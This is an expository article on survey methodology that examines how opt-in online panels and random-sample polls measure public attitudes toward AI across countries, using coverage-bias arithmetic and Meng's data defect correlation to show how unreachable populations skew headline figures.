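# Whether opt-in online panels can measure global attitudes toward advanced AI

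## Opinion surveys, opt-in panels and the people they can reach

An opinion survey estimates what a large population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. Many international surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) draw their respondents from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to answer online questionnaires, usually for small payments. Panel members are not a random sample, and adults who never go online cannot join. Survey researchers have long disagreed about how well the answers of such volunteers represent the views of a country, let alone the world. The disagreement has practical consequences for AI because officials, companies and journalists quote the figures.

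One such survey is the AI Monitor, which the polling company Ipsos runs online every year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual reference work on the field, takes its comparison of opinion across countries from the AI Monitor. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a web page on the newest round, describes excitement and nervousness as "nearly equal worldwide". According to Xinhua's *Ipsos study finds a majority of Malaysians see AI use positively* (2026), 70 percent of Malaysians think AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, against a global average of 55 percent. The article gives the number of Malaysian respondents, about 500, in its last line.

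Companies also commission surveys. In the autumn of 2025, Ipsos interviewed roughly 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google (Ipsos, 2026). Ministers quote company surveys. In June 2026, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication, Nezar Patria, told a conference in Jakarta that 92 percent of the country's knowledge workers use generative AI in their daily work (Antara News, *92 percent of Indonesian knowledge workers use generative AI*, 2026). He took the figure from a two-year-old Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries (Microsoft, 2024). The figure concerns use rather than opinion, but the coverage was fairly typical in that the headline gave the percentage and the article included nothing about who had answered.

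Academic papers can also be careless about claiming representative samples. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 papers that report public surveys about AI. Fourteen of them claimed a representative sample, but the reviewers found that the papers used the term so inconsistently that it created an "illusion of representation". The reviewers also note that US government strategy documents on AI often cite survey results, and that surveys have influenced British AI policy and the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI.

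### From a population to a percentage

The Malaysian figure comes from the same steps as any poll result. The researchers first choose a target population, which is everyone the survey claims to describe, in this case adults in Malaysia aged 18 to 74. They then need a way to reach that population, either a list, such as a register of home addresses (statisticians call the list a sampling frame), or, where no list exists, a recruitment source such as adverts on websites. They draw a sample from the list or source, and some of the people in the sample answer the questions. Most pollsters then apply weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population figures for characteristics such as age and sex. The share after weighting is the estimate that appears in the newspaper.

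In a probability sample, researchers select people at random, so that each member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If a town's register holds 10,000 adults and a pollster draws 500 of them at random, each adult has a one in twenty chance of being chosen, whatever they think or know about AI. Pew Research Center (2025), a US polling organisation, recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random from the whole country, which gives nearly every US adult some chance of being included.

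A nonprobability sample is one in which the chances of selection are unknown. According to Bailey and Brick's *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (2024), opt-in panels are an extremely popular kind in the United States. In *Online Panel Sample Quality* (2024), Andrew Mercer, a methodologist at Pew, diagrams how random-sample and opt-in surveys get their respondents. Random sampling follows a straight line from population to frame to selected sample to responding sample. Opt-in surveys follow a more complicated path, in which people come in from banner adverts, mobile apps and affiliate networks, most of them pass through a panel, and software called a router distributes them among several surveys at once.

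The name "opt-in" is a little misleading. *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* (Baker, Blumberg and colleagues, 2010), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), notes that every panel is voluntary, since even people whose addresses are drawn at random have to agree to join. The difference is that Pew selects households and then invites them, while an opt-in panel posts an offer and takes those who respond. Organisers who select people first can also include those who are offline. Some provide a computer and an internet connection, and the staff of Verian's Public Voice, the British panel used in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), interview them by telephone.

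### How opt-in panels recruit and pay

Panel companies place their offers where likely recruits will see them. A news site or online shop may add a box to its registration form that visitors can tick to join a panel, and the site earns a fee for each recruit. Sites that give points for online shopping list panels alongside the shops. Baker and colleagues also describe banner adverts, paid search results for phrases such as "market research", and bonuses for members who bring in friends. Very few people who see an offer accept it. In one academic project from the early 2000s that Baker and colleagues recount, a banner appeared more than 17 million times, 53,285 people clicked on it and 3,431 joined the panel, about one for every 5,000 displays.

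The mix of recruitment routes varies by region. In its answers to a standard set of questions for buyers of online samples, Ipsos (2022) wrote that anyone may join its panels. In the United States, 46 percent of its recruits came through social media and 51 percent through media agencies and affiliate networks (groups of websites that earn a commission for referring visitors). In Asia and the Pacific, affiliate networks alone brought in 72 percent. Comparing countries on such panels therefore partly means comparing people who were recruited in different ways.

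In *Panel quality as a core value* (2026), Dynata, a panel company that reports nearly 70 million members in 90 countries, answers the same questions and describes the people it recruits through each route. Members recruited through the loyalty schemes of airlines, hotels and shops tend to be older and better off than the population. Those recruited through partner websites and social networks tend to be younger and are often more interested in technology. Dynata blends these groups with people it recruits openly across the web, who it says mirror the general population well. The interest in technology deserves some attention in surveys about AI, because quotas, the usual safeguard, would miss it. A quota sets a target number of respondents for each group, such as 60 women aged 18 to 34, and the survey closes to that group once the target is met. A sample can therefore have the right number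 of young women but too many who follow technology news. Dynata recommends quotas on age and gender and adds others after discussion with the client.

New members usually confirm by email that they want to join, then fill in a profile with their age, sex, region and often much more. A typical session starts with a general invitation to take a survey. When the member clicks, a router removes surveys whose quotas are full or for which the member does not qualify, and a few screening questions (around ten at Dynata) determine which of the rest the member gets. Ipsos draws people at random within each demographic profile, using targets from census figures, but it draws them from the panel and not from the country's whole population. Ipsos also withholds a survey's topic until the member has started it. This is an advantage of panels, because people who are enthusiastic about AI or dread it cannot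 choose a survey for being about AI.

Opt-in panels offer small rewards for taking part. Members of YouGov's panel, which according to *Consuming Values* (2026) has more than 17 million people worldwide, collect points for gift cards or cinema tickets. Other companies use cash, air miles or prize draws, and a single Dynata sample of 1,000 people may involve dozens of rewards. In a 2003 study that Baker and colleagues cite, 59 percent of panel members gave the incentives as a reason for taking part, 42 percent gave curiosity, and 28 percent said they wanted their views heard.

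When a panel company cannot fill an order from its own panel, it buys respondents from others, often through an online marketplace. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) describes one such marketplace, Lucid, where about 375,000 people take part in studies every day. Researchers pay Lucid, which pays respondents at a rate that depends on their demographic profile and replaces, at no charge, those who fail an attention check. Buying from several panels risks surveying the same person more than once, because many people belong to more than one panel. An industry study of 17 US panels in 2009 found that 16 or 40 percent of respondents were duplicates, depending on the counting method.

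In river sampling, a company recruits people for a single survey from the websites or apps they are using, without keeping a panel. After a few qualifying questions, it sends them to whichever questionnaire needs them. Ipsos has a version that draws on social media and considers it better suited to short studies.

### Four kinds of error

Coverage error arises when a survey method cannot reach part of the target population. Castorena, Lupu and colleagues report in *Online Surveys in Latin America* that only 66 percent of people in the average Latin American country said they used the internet in 2020. The other third could not join any online panel, however the company chose its members. Brick, in the part of *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* that he wrote separately from Bailey, thinks people without internet access are probably only a small share of those who would never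 join an online panel.

Self-selection accounts for many of the rest. This error arises when people who choose to take part differ from those who could have but did not. Suppose two neighbours of the same age and income see an advert offering points for opinions, and only one clicks. If people who click are more at ease with new technology, a survey of them will overstate how comfortable the neighbourhood is with AI. Researchers who use opt-in samples often expect such differences. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a German-language survey on the recruitment platform Prolific, warned that the platform's members are likely to be younger, further to the left and better educated than the population. Prolific's reach is also uneven. *Nobody should control the end user* (2025) sought to survey Indian internet users but found too few Indians on Prolific, so the research team circulated a flyer through its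 own networks instead.

Nonresponse is the failure of selected people to answer. *Hybrid Panels* invited 6,032 eligible Prolific members, of whom 1,260 started and 1,201 finished. Some of the others may have come too late, since paid studies tend to close once they are full. Nonresponse is a bigger theoretical problem for random samples, because the mathematics assumes that everyone drawn replies. Michael Bailey, a political scientist at Georgetown University, notes that prominent US political polls now often get answers from 1 or 2 percent of the people they contact, and he proposes calling them "random contact" surveys. In one high-quality Pew poll he examined, the share of respondents with a high-school education or less was 11 percentage points below their share of the population.

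Low response rates make it harder to dismiss opt-in samples for not being random, because the random-sample polls that critics prefer are not fully random either. Brick accepts that these polls are not fully random but disputes how far this undermines the case for them. Pollsters who draw a random sample know whom they selected, often know something about those who did not respond, and can describe their efforts to reach them, whereas a panel company has data only on the people who answered. Brick adds that many studies have found fairly small errors in random samples even when few people responded.

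Measurement error is the gap between the answer a survey records and what is true of the person who gave it. It can arise even if every adult in the country takes part. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe the difficulty of writing questions for more than 140 countries, where wording that is plain in one place may confuse people in another. Someone who has never come across the term "artificial intelligence" may well tick "somewhat agree" to be polite, and the survey then records an opinion that person does not hold.

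### Why researchers use panels anyway

Opt-in surveys are much cheaper and faster than the alternatives. Raynes and Marlar (2026), two Gallup researchers who otherwise favour random samples, list cost as the advantage of opt-in samples. The provider that Castorena and colleagues hired in Latin America finished its fieldwork within one to two weeks. Mercer reports that online opt-in samples are now the most common method for election polls in the United States.

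In some regions, researchers who want an online survey often have to use opt-in panels. Castorena and colleagues found several experienced survey firms in Latin America, but none offered a probability-based online sample. Of the 43 panel providers in the region whose websites they checked, only six gave any information about sampling. A pollster there who wants a random sample has to interview people by telephone or in person, as Pew Research Center does in some countries for its global surveys, which combine telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. These methods take more time and money than an opt-in panel, and a company that wants figures for thirty countries within a fortnight will not use them.

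Professional advice has been cautious. Baker and colleagues advised researchers to avoid nonprobability panels when they need accurate population estimates, though task force member Doug Rivers of Stanford University disagreed with the conclusions and had his name taken off the report. US federal agencies rarely use opt-in panels to describe the public, partly because government guidance largely confines nonprobability samples to exploratory work. AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* (2023) sets out ways to assess both probability and nonprobability online samples, including their self-selection and coverage of people offline. Brick, despite his doubts, grants that where a random sample is impossible, the risk of acting on a flawed estimate has to be weighed against the risk of acting with no estimate.

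### What "attitudes toward advanced AI" can mean

How much these errors matter also depends on the survey's topic, and "AI" in a questionnaire may mean several things. Tahaei and colleagues adopt a broad definition from a US standards agency but acknowledge that the term's meaning is still changing.

The most familiar survey questions are about everyday products, such as whether AI products and services make people nervous or have more benefits than drawbacks. People answer these partly from experience, and online volunteers probably have more of it than their neighbours, especially where many adults are offline. Other questions are about trust in regulators. Pew, for example, has asked Americans how much they trust various countries and institutions to regulate AI. People who have never used a chatbot can have firm views on this, and those views may reflect their politics more than their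 opinion of the technology.

Attitudes to future AI systems that are more capable than people, and perhaps beyond their control, are a separate matter again. GZERO Media (2026) reported an international poll in which many respondents named scenarios where AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Hardly anyone has experience of such systems, so answers are likely to depend more on the question's wording and on what respondents have recently read or watched. Someone may also use a chatbot every day and still fear what its successors will do. The Malaysian figure of 70 percent comes from a question about AI products and services, so it does not measure views on superhuman AI.

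## The global AI surveys and how each finds its respondents

At least nine recent surveys have asked people in 15 or more countries about AI. Ipsos runs two of them. Its AI Monitor covered 32 countries in March and April 2026, and Ipsos publishes the results in national editions such as *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026). Its survey for Google covered 21 countries in autumn 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest opt-in survey of the group, which a University of Melbourne team carried out with the accounting firm KPMG. YouGov surveyed 17 markets in December 2024. The London consultancy Public First polled 15 countries for a 2026 report, which Zhang and Johnson summarised for GZERO Media in *AI becomes a top global concern*. University of Toronto researchers surveyed 21 countries in late 2023, according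 to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*.

The other surveys select at least some of their respondents at random. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) hired the polling agency GeoPoll to survey 21 countries, and UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) describes the method. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, funds the World Risk Poll as part of the Gallup World Poll. The World Risk Poll has included AI as a topic, and the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026* (2026) explains how the newest wave worked.

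| Survey | Countries | People | Mode | Selection | Population it is meant to represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, AI Monitor 2026 | 32 | 23,532 | Online | Opt-in | Adults under 75; in 15 countries, only the "connected" part |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | 47 | 48,340 | Online | Opt-in | All adults, on gender, age and region |
| Ipsos for Google, 2025 | 21 | About 21,000 | Online | Opt-in; random in the US | All adults, after weighting |
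| YouGov, 2024 | 17 | 501 to 2,003 per market | Online | Opt-in | All adults in 13 markets; urban adults in two; online adults in two |
| Public First, 2026 | 15 | Over 18,000 | Not given by Zhang and Johnson | Not given | Not given |
| University of Toronto, 2023 | 21 | Nearly 24,000 | Not given by the Schwartz Reisman Institute | Not given | Countries with over half the world's people |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 25 | In the US, 3,605 and 5,023 in two surveys | Face to face, telephone, online | Random | All adults |
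| Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025 | 140 | 143,459 | Face to face in 93, telephone in 46, online in China | Random, except in China | Residents aged 15 and over |
| UNDP, 2024–25 | 21 | 21,214 | Telephone in 19, online in Germany and the US | Partly random | National populations |

Sample size is a poor guide to which of these surveys to trust. Most interviewed about 1,000 people per country, so the large totals mainly reflect how many countries each survey covered. The last two columns show the differences that matter.

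### What the opt-in surveys claim

Ipsos describes 15 of the 32 national samples in the AI Monitor as more urban, more educated or more affluent than their countries as a whole, and advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population. This caveat is hard to use because "connected" doesn't indicate how large a group the sample represents. It could describe nine in ten adults in one country and four in ten in another.

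A second limit of the "32-country average," which Ipsos also states, is that it doesn't adjust for population size. Singapore, with about six million people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The average share of respondents who say AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks is 55 percent (the "global average" that Xinhua compared with Malaysia's 70). Weighting the same 32 figures by population raises it to roughly 71 percent, because China, at 85 percent, and India, at 80, together have more than half of the 32 countries' population. The weighted figure wouldn't represent world opinion either, because the survey leaves out Nigeria and Pakistan and includes only one African country, South Africa.

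Gillespie and colleagues make a bolder claim, calling their samples "nationally representative of the adult population on gender, age and regional distribution". The samples match official statistics on those three characteristics but may not be representative in other ways. The team notes in an endnote that the respondents came from panels supplied by Dynata.

According to an appendix, the team had difficulty reaching people over 65 in eight countries. This group should have made up 27 percent of the sample in both Slovenia and Portugal, but made up only 11 percent in Slovenia and 17 percent in Portugal. Costa Rica is not among the eight, although only 1 percent of its respondents were 65 or older. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population. The widest gap is probably in education. People with university degrees made up 87 percent of the Indian sample, 82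 percent of the Egyptian and 78 percent of the Nigerian, although most adults in these countries have no degree.

The team knew about this problem and tested for it by comparing countries again with a statistical method that holds age and education constant. The differences between advanced and emerging economies remained, which is reasonable evidence that a surplus of graduates does not by itself produce the gap in attitudes. The test is weaker evidence about Indians without degrees, because the sample included only about 130 of them, all of whom had joined an online panel. The test also does not change the published percentages. The report puts regular or semi-regular AI use at 92 percent in both India and Nigeria. It also says that use in most emerging economies is above 70 percent "of the population", but the samples cannot support a claim about the whole population.

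For its Google survey, Ipsos drew American respondents from KnowledgePanel, which it recruits by random selection, and everyone else from its own opt-in panels, partner panels and river sampling. Ipsos (2026) describes the sample outside the United States as "randomly drawn", but it was drawn only from these volunteers, and Ipsos says the sample "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense". Ipsos weighted the answers to census figures for gender, age and region, and for education where it had them. It reports a credibility interval for the opt-in countries, because a margin of error doesn't apply to them.

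Any comparison between the United States and the other 20 countries in this survey therefore mixes a difference in opinion with a difference in method. The effect of the method may be small in some countries. Canada is a very close match for the United States, and 34 percent of Canadians were not excited at all about using AI for companionship, compared with 36 percent of Americans. But one question in two rich countries is weak evidence about India or Nigeria, where far more people are offline. The release has no equivalent of the "connected" caveat for either country, even though the same company considers such a caveat necessary for 15 countries in the AI Monitor.

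YouGov labels its samples the most clearly of the opt-in group. It describes its samples in Mexico and India as representative of urban adults, those in Indonesia and Hong Kong as representative of adults online, and the other 13 as nationally representative. Readers can therefore tell that the Indian figure excludes rural adults. YouGov still combines all 17 markets into results for "respondents worldwide", 22 percent of whom felt cautious about AI's growing role in everyday life.

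The method is least clear for the Public First and Toronto surveys. Zhang and Johnson list Public First's 15 countries but not how the firm reached people in them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's announcement gives 12 languages and more than 1,000 respondents per country, but not the interview mode. It adds that the combined populations of the 21 countries "represent more than half of the world's population", which doesn't show whether the respondents were representative of those populations. Across these countries, which include Kenya and Pakistan, an average of 40 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT about a year after its release. This hints at an online sample but doesn't establish one.

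### Surveys that select people at random

The World Risk Poll interviews people at home or by telephone, so it can include people who would never join a panel. In the 93 countries where interviewers go door to door, Gallup first selects 100 to 125 small areas at random, giving more populous areas a greater chance where it has population data. The interviewer begins at a fixed address, turns right and visits every third household, making up to three attempts at each. A computer then picks one resident aged 15 or over. In countries where Gallup interviews by telephone, it uses random digit dialling (calling numbers that a computer generates at random) or a representative list of numbers. Gallup translated the 2025 questionnaire into more than 130 languages.

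This procedure overrepresents people who are often at home and willing to talk, because the interviewer moves on to another household if the chosen resident refuses or cannot be found. A larger exception is China, one of the world's two most populous countries, where even the most careful of these surveys depends on volunteers. Gallup surveyed China through commercial opt-in panels in 2023 and again in 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Lloyd's Register Foundation calls the poll a "global, nationally representative study" but plainly states the exception in its method document.

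The foundation lists AI among the subjects of earlier waves, while most of the new material for 2025 concerned climate and disasters. Gallup has since included AI questions in its 2026 World Poll, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports results from the first 37 countries.

UNDP's survey is harder to classify. GeoPoll interviewed people by telephone in 19 countries and used randomly recruited web panels in Germany and the United States. Telephone interviews can reach adults who have a phone but no internet connection, and the survey covers countries that the Ipsos and Melbourne surveys leave out, such as Comoros, Fiji and Kyrgyzstan. UNDP describes the results as nationally representative, but it also writes that GeoPoll used random dialling only "in some cases", and it doesn't name the countries. UNDP adds in a footnote that random dialling reached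 people "beyond pre-existing contact lists", which suggests that the numbers came from such lists elsewhere. If GeoPoll worked from a contact list in Nigeria, for instance, the Nigerian sample was not a probability sample, even if it met quotas for age, gender and education. A reader comparing UNDP's Nigerian results with Melbourne's therefore cannot tell how much of any difference is due to random selection.

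Pew recruits its US panel by sampling home addresses, and members answer online or by telephone. The US part of its 2025 study consisted of two surveys. In March, Pew asked 3,605 people whom they trusted to regulate AI, and in June it asked 5,023 people how aware of AI they were and how they felt about it. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a newer wave with 37 countries.

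### How the caveats disappear

Few people who quote these surveys will have read the method statements, and the organisations that produce the figures sometimes omit caveats themselves. *The British reserve*, Ipsos's own article about its AI Monitor, states that "the world is almost evenly split between excitement and nervousness". It then compares British nervousness with "the 32-country average" and British excitement with "the global average", although both are the same kind of average from the same survey.

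The shorter versions of the Melbourne study omit some or all of its sampling caveats. The full report lists a shortage of older people, an urban skew and a surplus of graduates. The summary by Gillespie and colleagues on the Melbourne Business School website includes the first two in a footnote but leaves out education. The footnote describes the shortage of over-65s as "slight", which is odd given that Slovenia's sample had fewer than half the older people it needed. The abstract in the university's repository includes the claim of nationally representative sampling but none of the exceptions. Someone who reads only the abstract will have more confidence in the sample than the research team's own appendix justifies.

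The AI Index brings such figures to a much wider audience. The first highlight of its survey chapter, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), is that "globally" the share of respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, based on the AI Monitor. Stanford HAI states that the 2025 round covered 30 countries and 23,216 adults, and that the set of countries has changed over the years. But it omits Ipsos's warning about connected respondents and presents a simple average of countries as a global result.

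Seven pages later, the same chapter reports the Melbourne findings on AI at work and cautions that Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and better educated, and that online surveys "can overrepresent younger, more urban, and more educated respondents in emerging economies". It also observes that workers in emerging economies use AI the most in the Melbourne data, whereas population-level data show adoption rising with national income. The caution about online samples applies equally to the AI Monitor, but Stanford HAI attaches it only to the Melbourne survey.

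The chapter generalizes from other surveys in much the same way. It calls people surveyed in Google's 21 countries "worldwide respondents", and it uses a median of Pew's 25 countries to report that the European Union is "globally" more trusted than the United States or China to regulate AI. Pew selects its respondents randomly, which gives good national samples in the countries it surveys but no information about the rest. Even so, Pew's own 2026 headline begins with "Globally".

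News headlines generalize further. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* is based on the Public First poll, where clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead of the United States. YouGov, introducing a paper on Western societies, describes surveys in 12 countries as assessing the effects of AI and social media on democracy and society "worldwide".

### AI products and more capable AI

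Most of the questions in these surveys are about current AI, like the AI Monitor's central items on products and services. Ipsos's questions about the future cover the next three to five years, or the next five for AI's effect on the respondent's job. The job question comes closest to the subject of more capable systems, since a person who expects AI to replace them is making a prediction about its future abilities.

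Gillespie and colleagues gave respondents a definition of AI adapted from the OECD's, then randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. This is good practice because it makes people answering the same question more likely to have the same thing in mind. It also keeps the answers close to existing uses. The Toronto survey covered AI safety and AI's future effect on jobs, YouGov asked about everyday life over the next decade, and Pew's 2026 wave asked about jobs and economic inequality. These questions concern the future, but none asks respondents to imagine a system more capable than people.

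Among the international surveys, Public First's poll deals most directly with losing control of AI, but its published summary leaves out how it found its respondents. Loss of human control over advanced AI systems was among the most common fears in the poll, along with job losses and misuse. Zhang and Johnson report that slightly more than one respondent in three named AI development as a leading worry for the next five years. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked Americans about much more capable AI, and the AI Index includes the public's forecasts of rapid AI progress by 2030 and of a transformative technological event by 2040.

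## How missing people change a percentage, and what weighting can repair

The error in an online survey depends on how many people it cannot reach and how much their views differ from those of the people it reaches. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76 percent of the world's population uses the internet, including 93 percent of people in high-income countries but only 32 percent in low-income ones (ITU, 2026).

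ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts the share of people online in 2024 at 77 percent in Asia and the Pacific, 70 percent in the Arab states and 36 percent in Africa. The African region includes Nigeria, which the Melbourne team surveyed online, and Kenya, which the Toronto researchers covered. A country's share can differ greatly from its region's average, and national figures are published later. Our World in Data's *Share of individuals using the internet* (2026) gives ITU's national figures up to 2024. All these percentages include children, so the shares of adults online will differ somewhat.

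ITU estimates that 97 percent of people live within reach of a 3G network or better, so most of the 24 percent who are offline could connect if they had the money, the skills or the desire. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of average income, three times a widely used affordability target. Worldwide, 63 percent of rural residents use the internet, compared with 82 percent of urban residents. Poor and rural people may well see AI differently from prosperous city dwellers, and if they do, their absence would skew a panel's percentages.

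Telephone surveys such as UNDP's reach further than online panels, but they also have gaps in coverage, because only 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

### Offline share times the gap in opinion

Suppose a survey reaches everyone who is online and nobody else. Write *w* for the share of adults who are offline, *O* for the percentage of online people who approve of AI and *F* for the percentage of offline people who do. The true national figure is (1 − *w*) × *O* + *w* × *F*. The survey finds *O*, so its error is *O* minus that figure, which simplifies to:

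error = *w* × (*O* − *F*)

Leaving out people who are offline causes an error that survey researchers call coverage bias. It equals the share of people who are offline multiplied by the difference in opinion between people online and offline, so it is zero if everyone is online or if the two groups think the same. If approval were 30 percentage points higher among people online, the error would be about 2 points in a country where 7 percent are offline, the high-income average, and about 20 points where 68 percent are offline, the low-income average.

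In a hypothetical country, half of adults have more schooling than the other half. Adults in the more educated half are three times as likely to be online, and in both halves, people who are online view AI more favorably than people who are not.

| | Less schooled | More schooled | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all adults | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Online | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Approve of AI, among those online | 58% | 74% | 70% |
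| Approve of AI, among those offline | 35% | 50% | 40% |
| Approve of AI, online and offline together | 39.6% | 64.4% | 52% |

If 60 percent of adults are offline, and 70 percent of online adults approve but only 40 percent of offline adults do, then 52 percent of all adults approve. An online survey would find 70 percent, which is 18 points too high. The error equals the offline share multiplied by the gap in approval between the two groups (0.6 × 30 = 18). A newspaper would report that seven in ten adults approve when opinion is close to evenly split.

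In real countries, pollsters can look up what share of people are offline, but a survey that misses those people cannot measure how their opinions differ from those of people online. This difference also varies from question to question.

### Volunteers among the people online

So far the example has assumed that the survey gets a fair cross-section of people online, but opt-in panels are made up of volunteers. Suppose the invented country has 50 million adults, of whom 20 million are online. Suppose also that 9 in every 1,000 online adults who approve of AI join a panel, compared with 7 in every 1,000 other online adults. The panel then has 126,000 members who approve and 42,000 who do not, so approval in the panel is 75 percent. Self-selection therefore adds 5 points to the 18 from coverage, for a total error of 23 points.

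Concealing a survey's topic, as Ipsos does, would not prevent this difference, because it arises when people decide whether to join the panel at all. That decision may depend on how comfortable they are with technology in general. The rest of the example ignores self-selection and keeps the online figure at 70 percent, an assumption that favors the pollster.

### Meng's identity

Coverage and self-selection are only two of the reasons why a person may be missing from a sample. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng put all of them into one formula. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three numbers:

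error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that the sample includes. *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question, its maximum is 0.5, reached when the population is evenly split. *ρ* (rho), which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer, such as approving of AI. It is zero if approvers and non-approvers are equally likely to take part, and positive if approvers are more likely to.

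The derivation starts with two numbers for every adult. *R* is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and *G* is 1 for people who approve and 0 for everyone else. The approval rate in the sample equals the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, the population average of *R*. Subtracting the true approval rate leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this standard deviation by *f* gives the middle term.

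To check this in the invented country, suppose a pollster interviewed all 20 million online adults. Then *f* would be 0.4, and *R* × *G* would average 0.28, because 28 percent of all adults are online and approve. Dividing 0.28 by 0.4 gives 0.70, which is 0.18 above the truth. The correlation is 0.294, the middle term is 1.225 and *σ* is 0.5, and multiplying them also gives 0.18.

With a more realistic sample of about 1,000 people, the middle term rises to 224, and a correlation of only 0.0016 produces the same 18-point error. In most research, a correlation that small would be negligible. In a simple random sample from 50 million adults, though, the correlation is typically around 0.00014, about eleven times smaller. Random selection is valuable because it keeps this correlation close to zero for every question a survey might ask.

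Meng also converts biased samples into an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally inaccurate on average. For the invented country's online survey, the effective sample size is about 8 people. Interviewing 100,000 online adults instead of 1,000 would barely change that number, because the larger sample would still leave out the same 60 percent of the country. The large samples in the Melbourne study and the AI Monitor are therefore not evidence that their results are accurate.

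Meng's example was the 2016 presidential election in the United States. He guessed that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign together surveyed about 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From an election survey that drew most of its respondents from opt-in panels, he estimated a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers estimate Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as 400 answers from a simple random sample. A slightly lower response rate among Trump's supporters is enough to produce this result, such as 0.95 percent compared with 1.05 percent among other voters.

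A large nonrandom dataset can be more accurate than a small random survey. Meng compares administrative records covering 80 percent of a population with a random survey of 1 percent, of whom 60 percent respond. The records are more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. No opt-in panel covers close to 80 percent of the world's population, and Dynata's entire membership is less than 1 percent of it.

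Meng points out that nobody can calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. It can be calculated only once the true population figure is known, as after an election, and no comparable result exists for a country's attitudes toward AI.

Michael Bailey, in his half of the brief by Bailey and Brick, also concludes from Meng's work that the error in nonrandom samples grows with population size. He imagines ranking people by how eager they are to answer. If eagerness is related to opinion and the 20 most eager people reply, their opinions will be more unusual in a large population than in a small one. Contacting people at random limits this error because the respondents are then the most eager of the people the pollster called, not of the entire country.

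This probably overstates how much population size matters for opt-in panels. In the invented country, 9 in 1,000 approvers and 7 in 1,000 other people join, so the panel shows 75 percent approval whether the country has 5 million adults or 500 million. Meng's own version, the "law of large populations", compares studies that share the same data defect correlation, and he considers it an open problem how that correlation behaves as populations grow. The share of people who are offline seems more useful than population size for judging an online survey about AI.

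### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Researchers can calculate the data defect correlation when an official count exists, as it did for COVID-19 vaccinations in 2021. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*) compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of American adults who had received a first dose. A survey run with Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 every two weeks, and a survey by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000 per wave.

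The two largest surveys had the largest errors. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 points and Household Pulse by 14, while the Axios–Ipsos survey was off by 4. Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that the Facebook survey put vaccination at 70 percent, compared with 53 percent in the CDC's count. The CDC's figures are also flawed, but even if they were off by 5 percent, the Facebook survey's error would be at least 14 points. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10.

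None of these surveys used an opt-in panel. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from the 81 percent for which it had a phone number or email address. The Axios–Ipsos survey used KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's randomly recruited American panel, which supplies tablets and internet access to members who lack them. The comparison shows how inaccurate a survey can be when it starts from an incomplete list and many people on the list don't answer, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate opt-in panels are.

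Part of the Facebook survey's error came from having too few adults with less education. Even after weighting, adults who had gone no further than high school made up 21 percent of its sample, compared with 39 percent of the population, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. But Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. The result was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. They conclude that careful recruitment matters at least as much as weighting.

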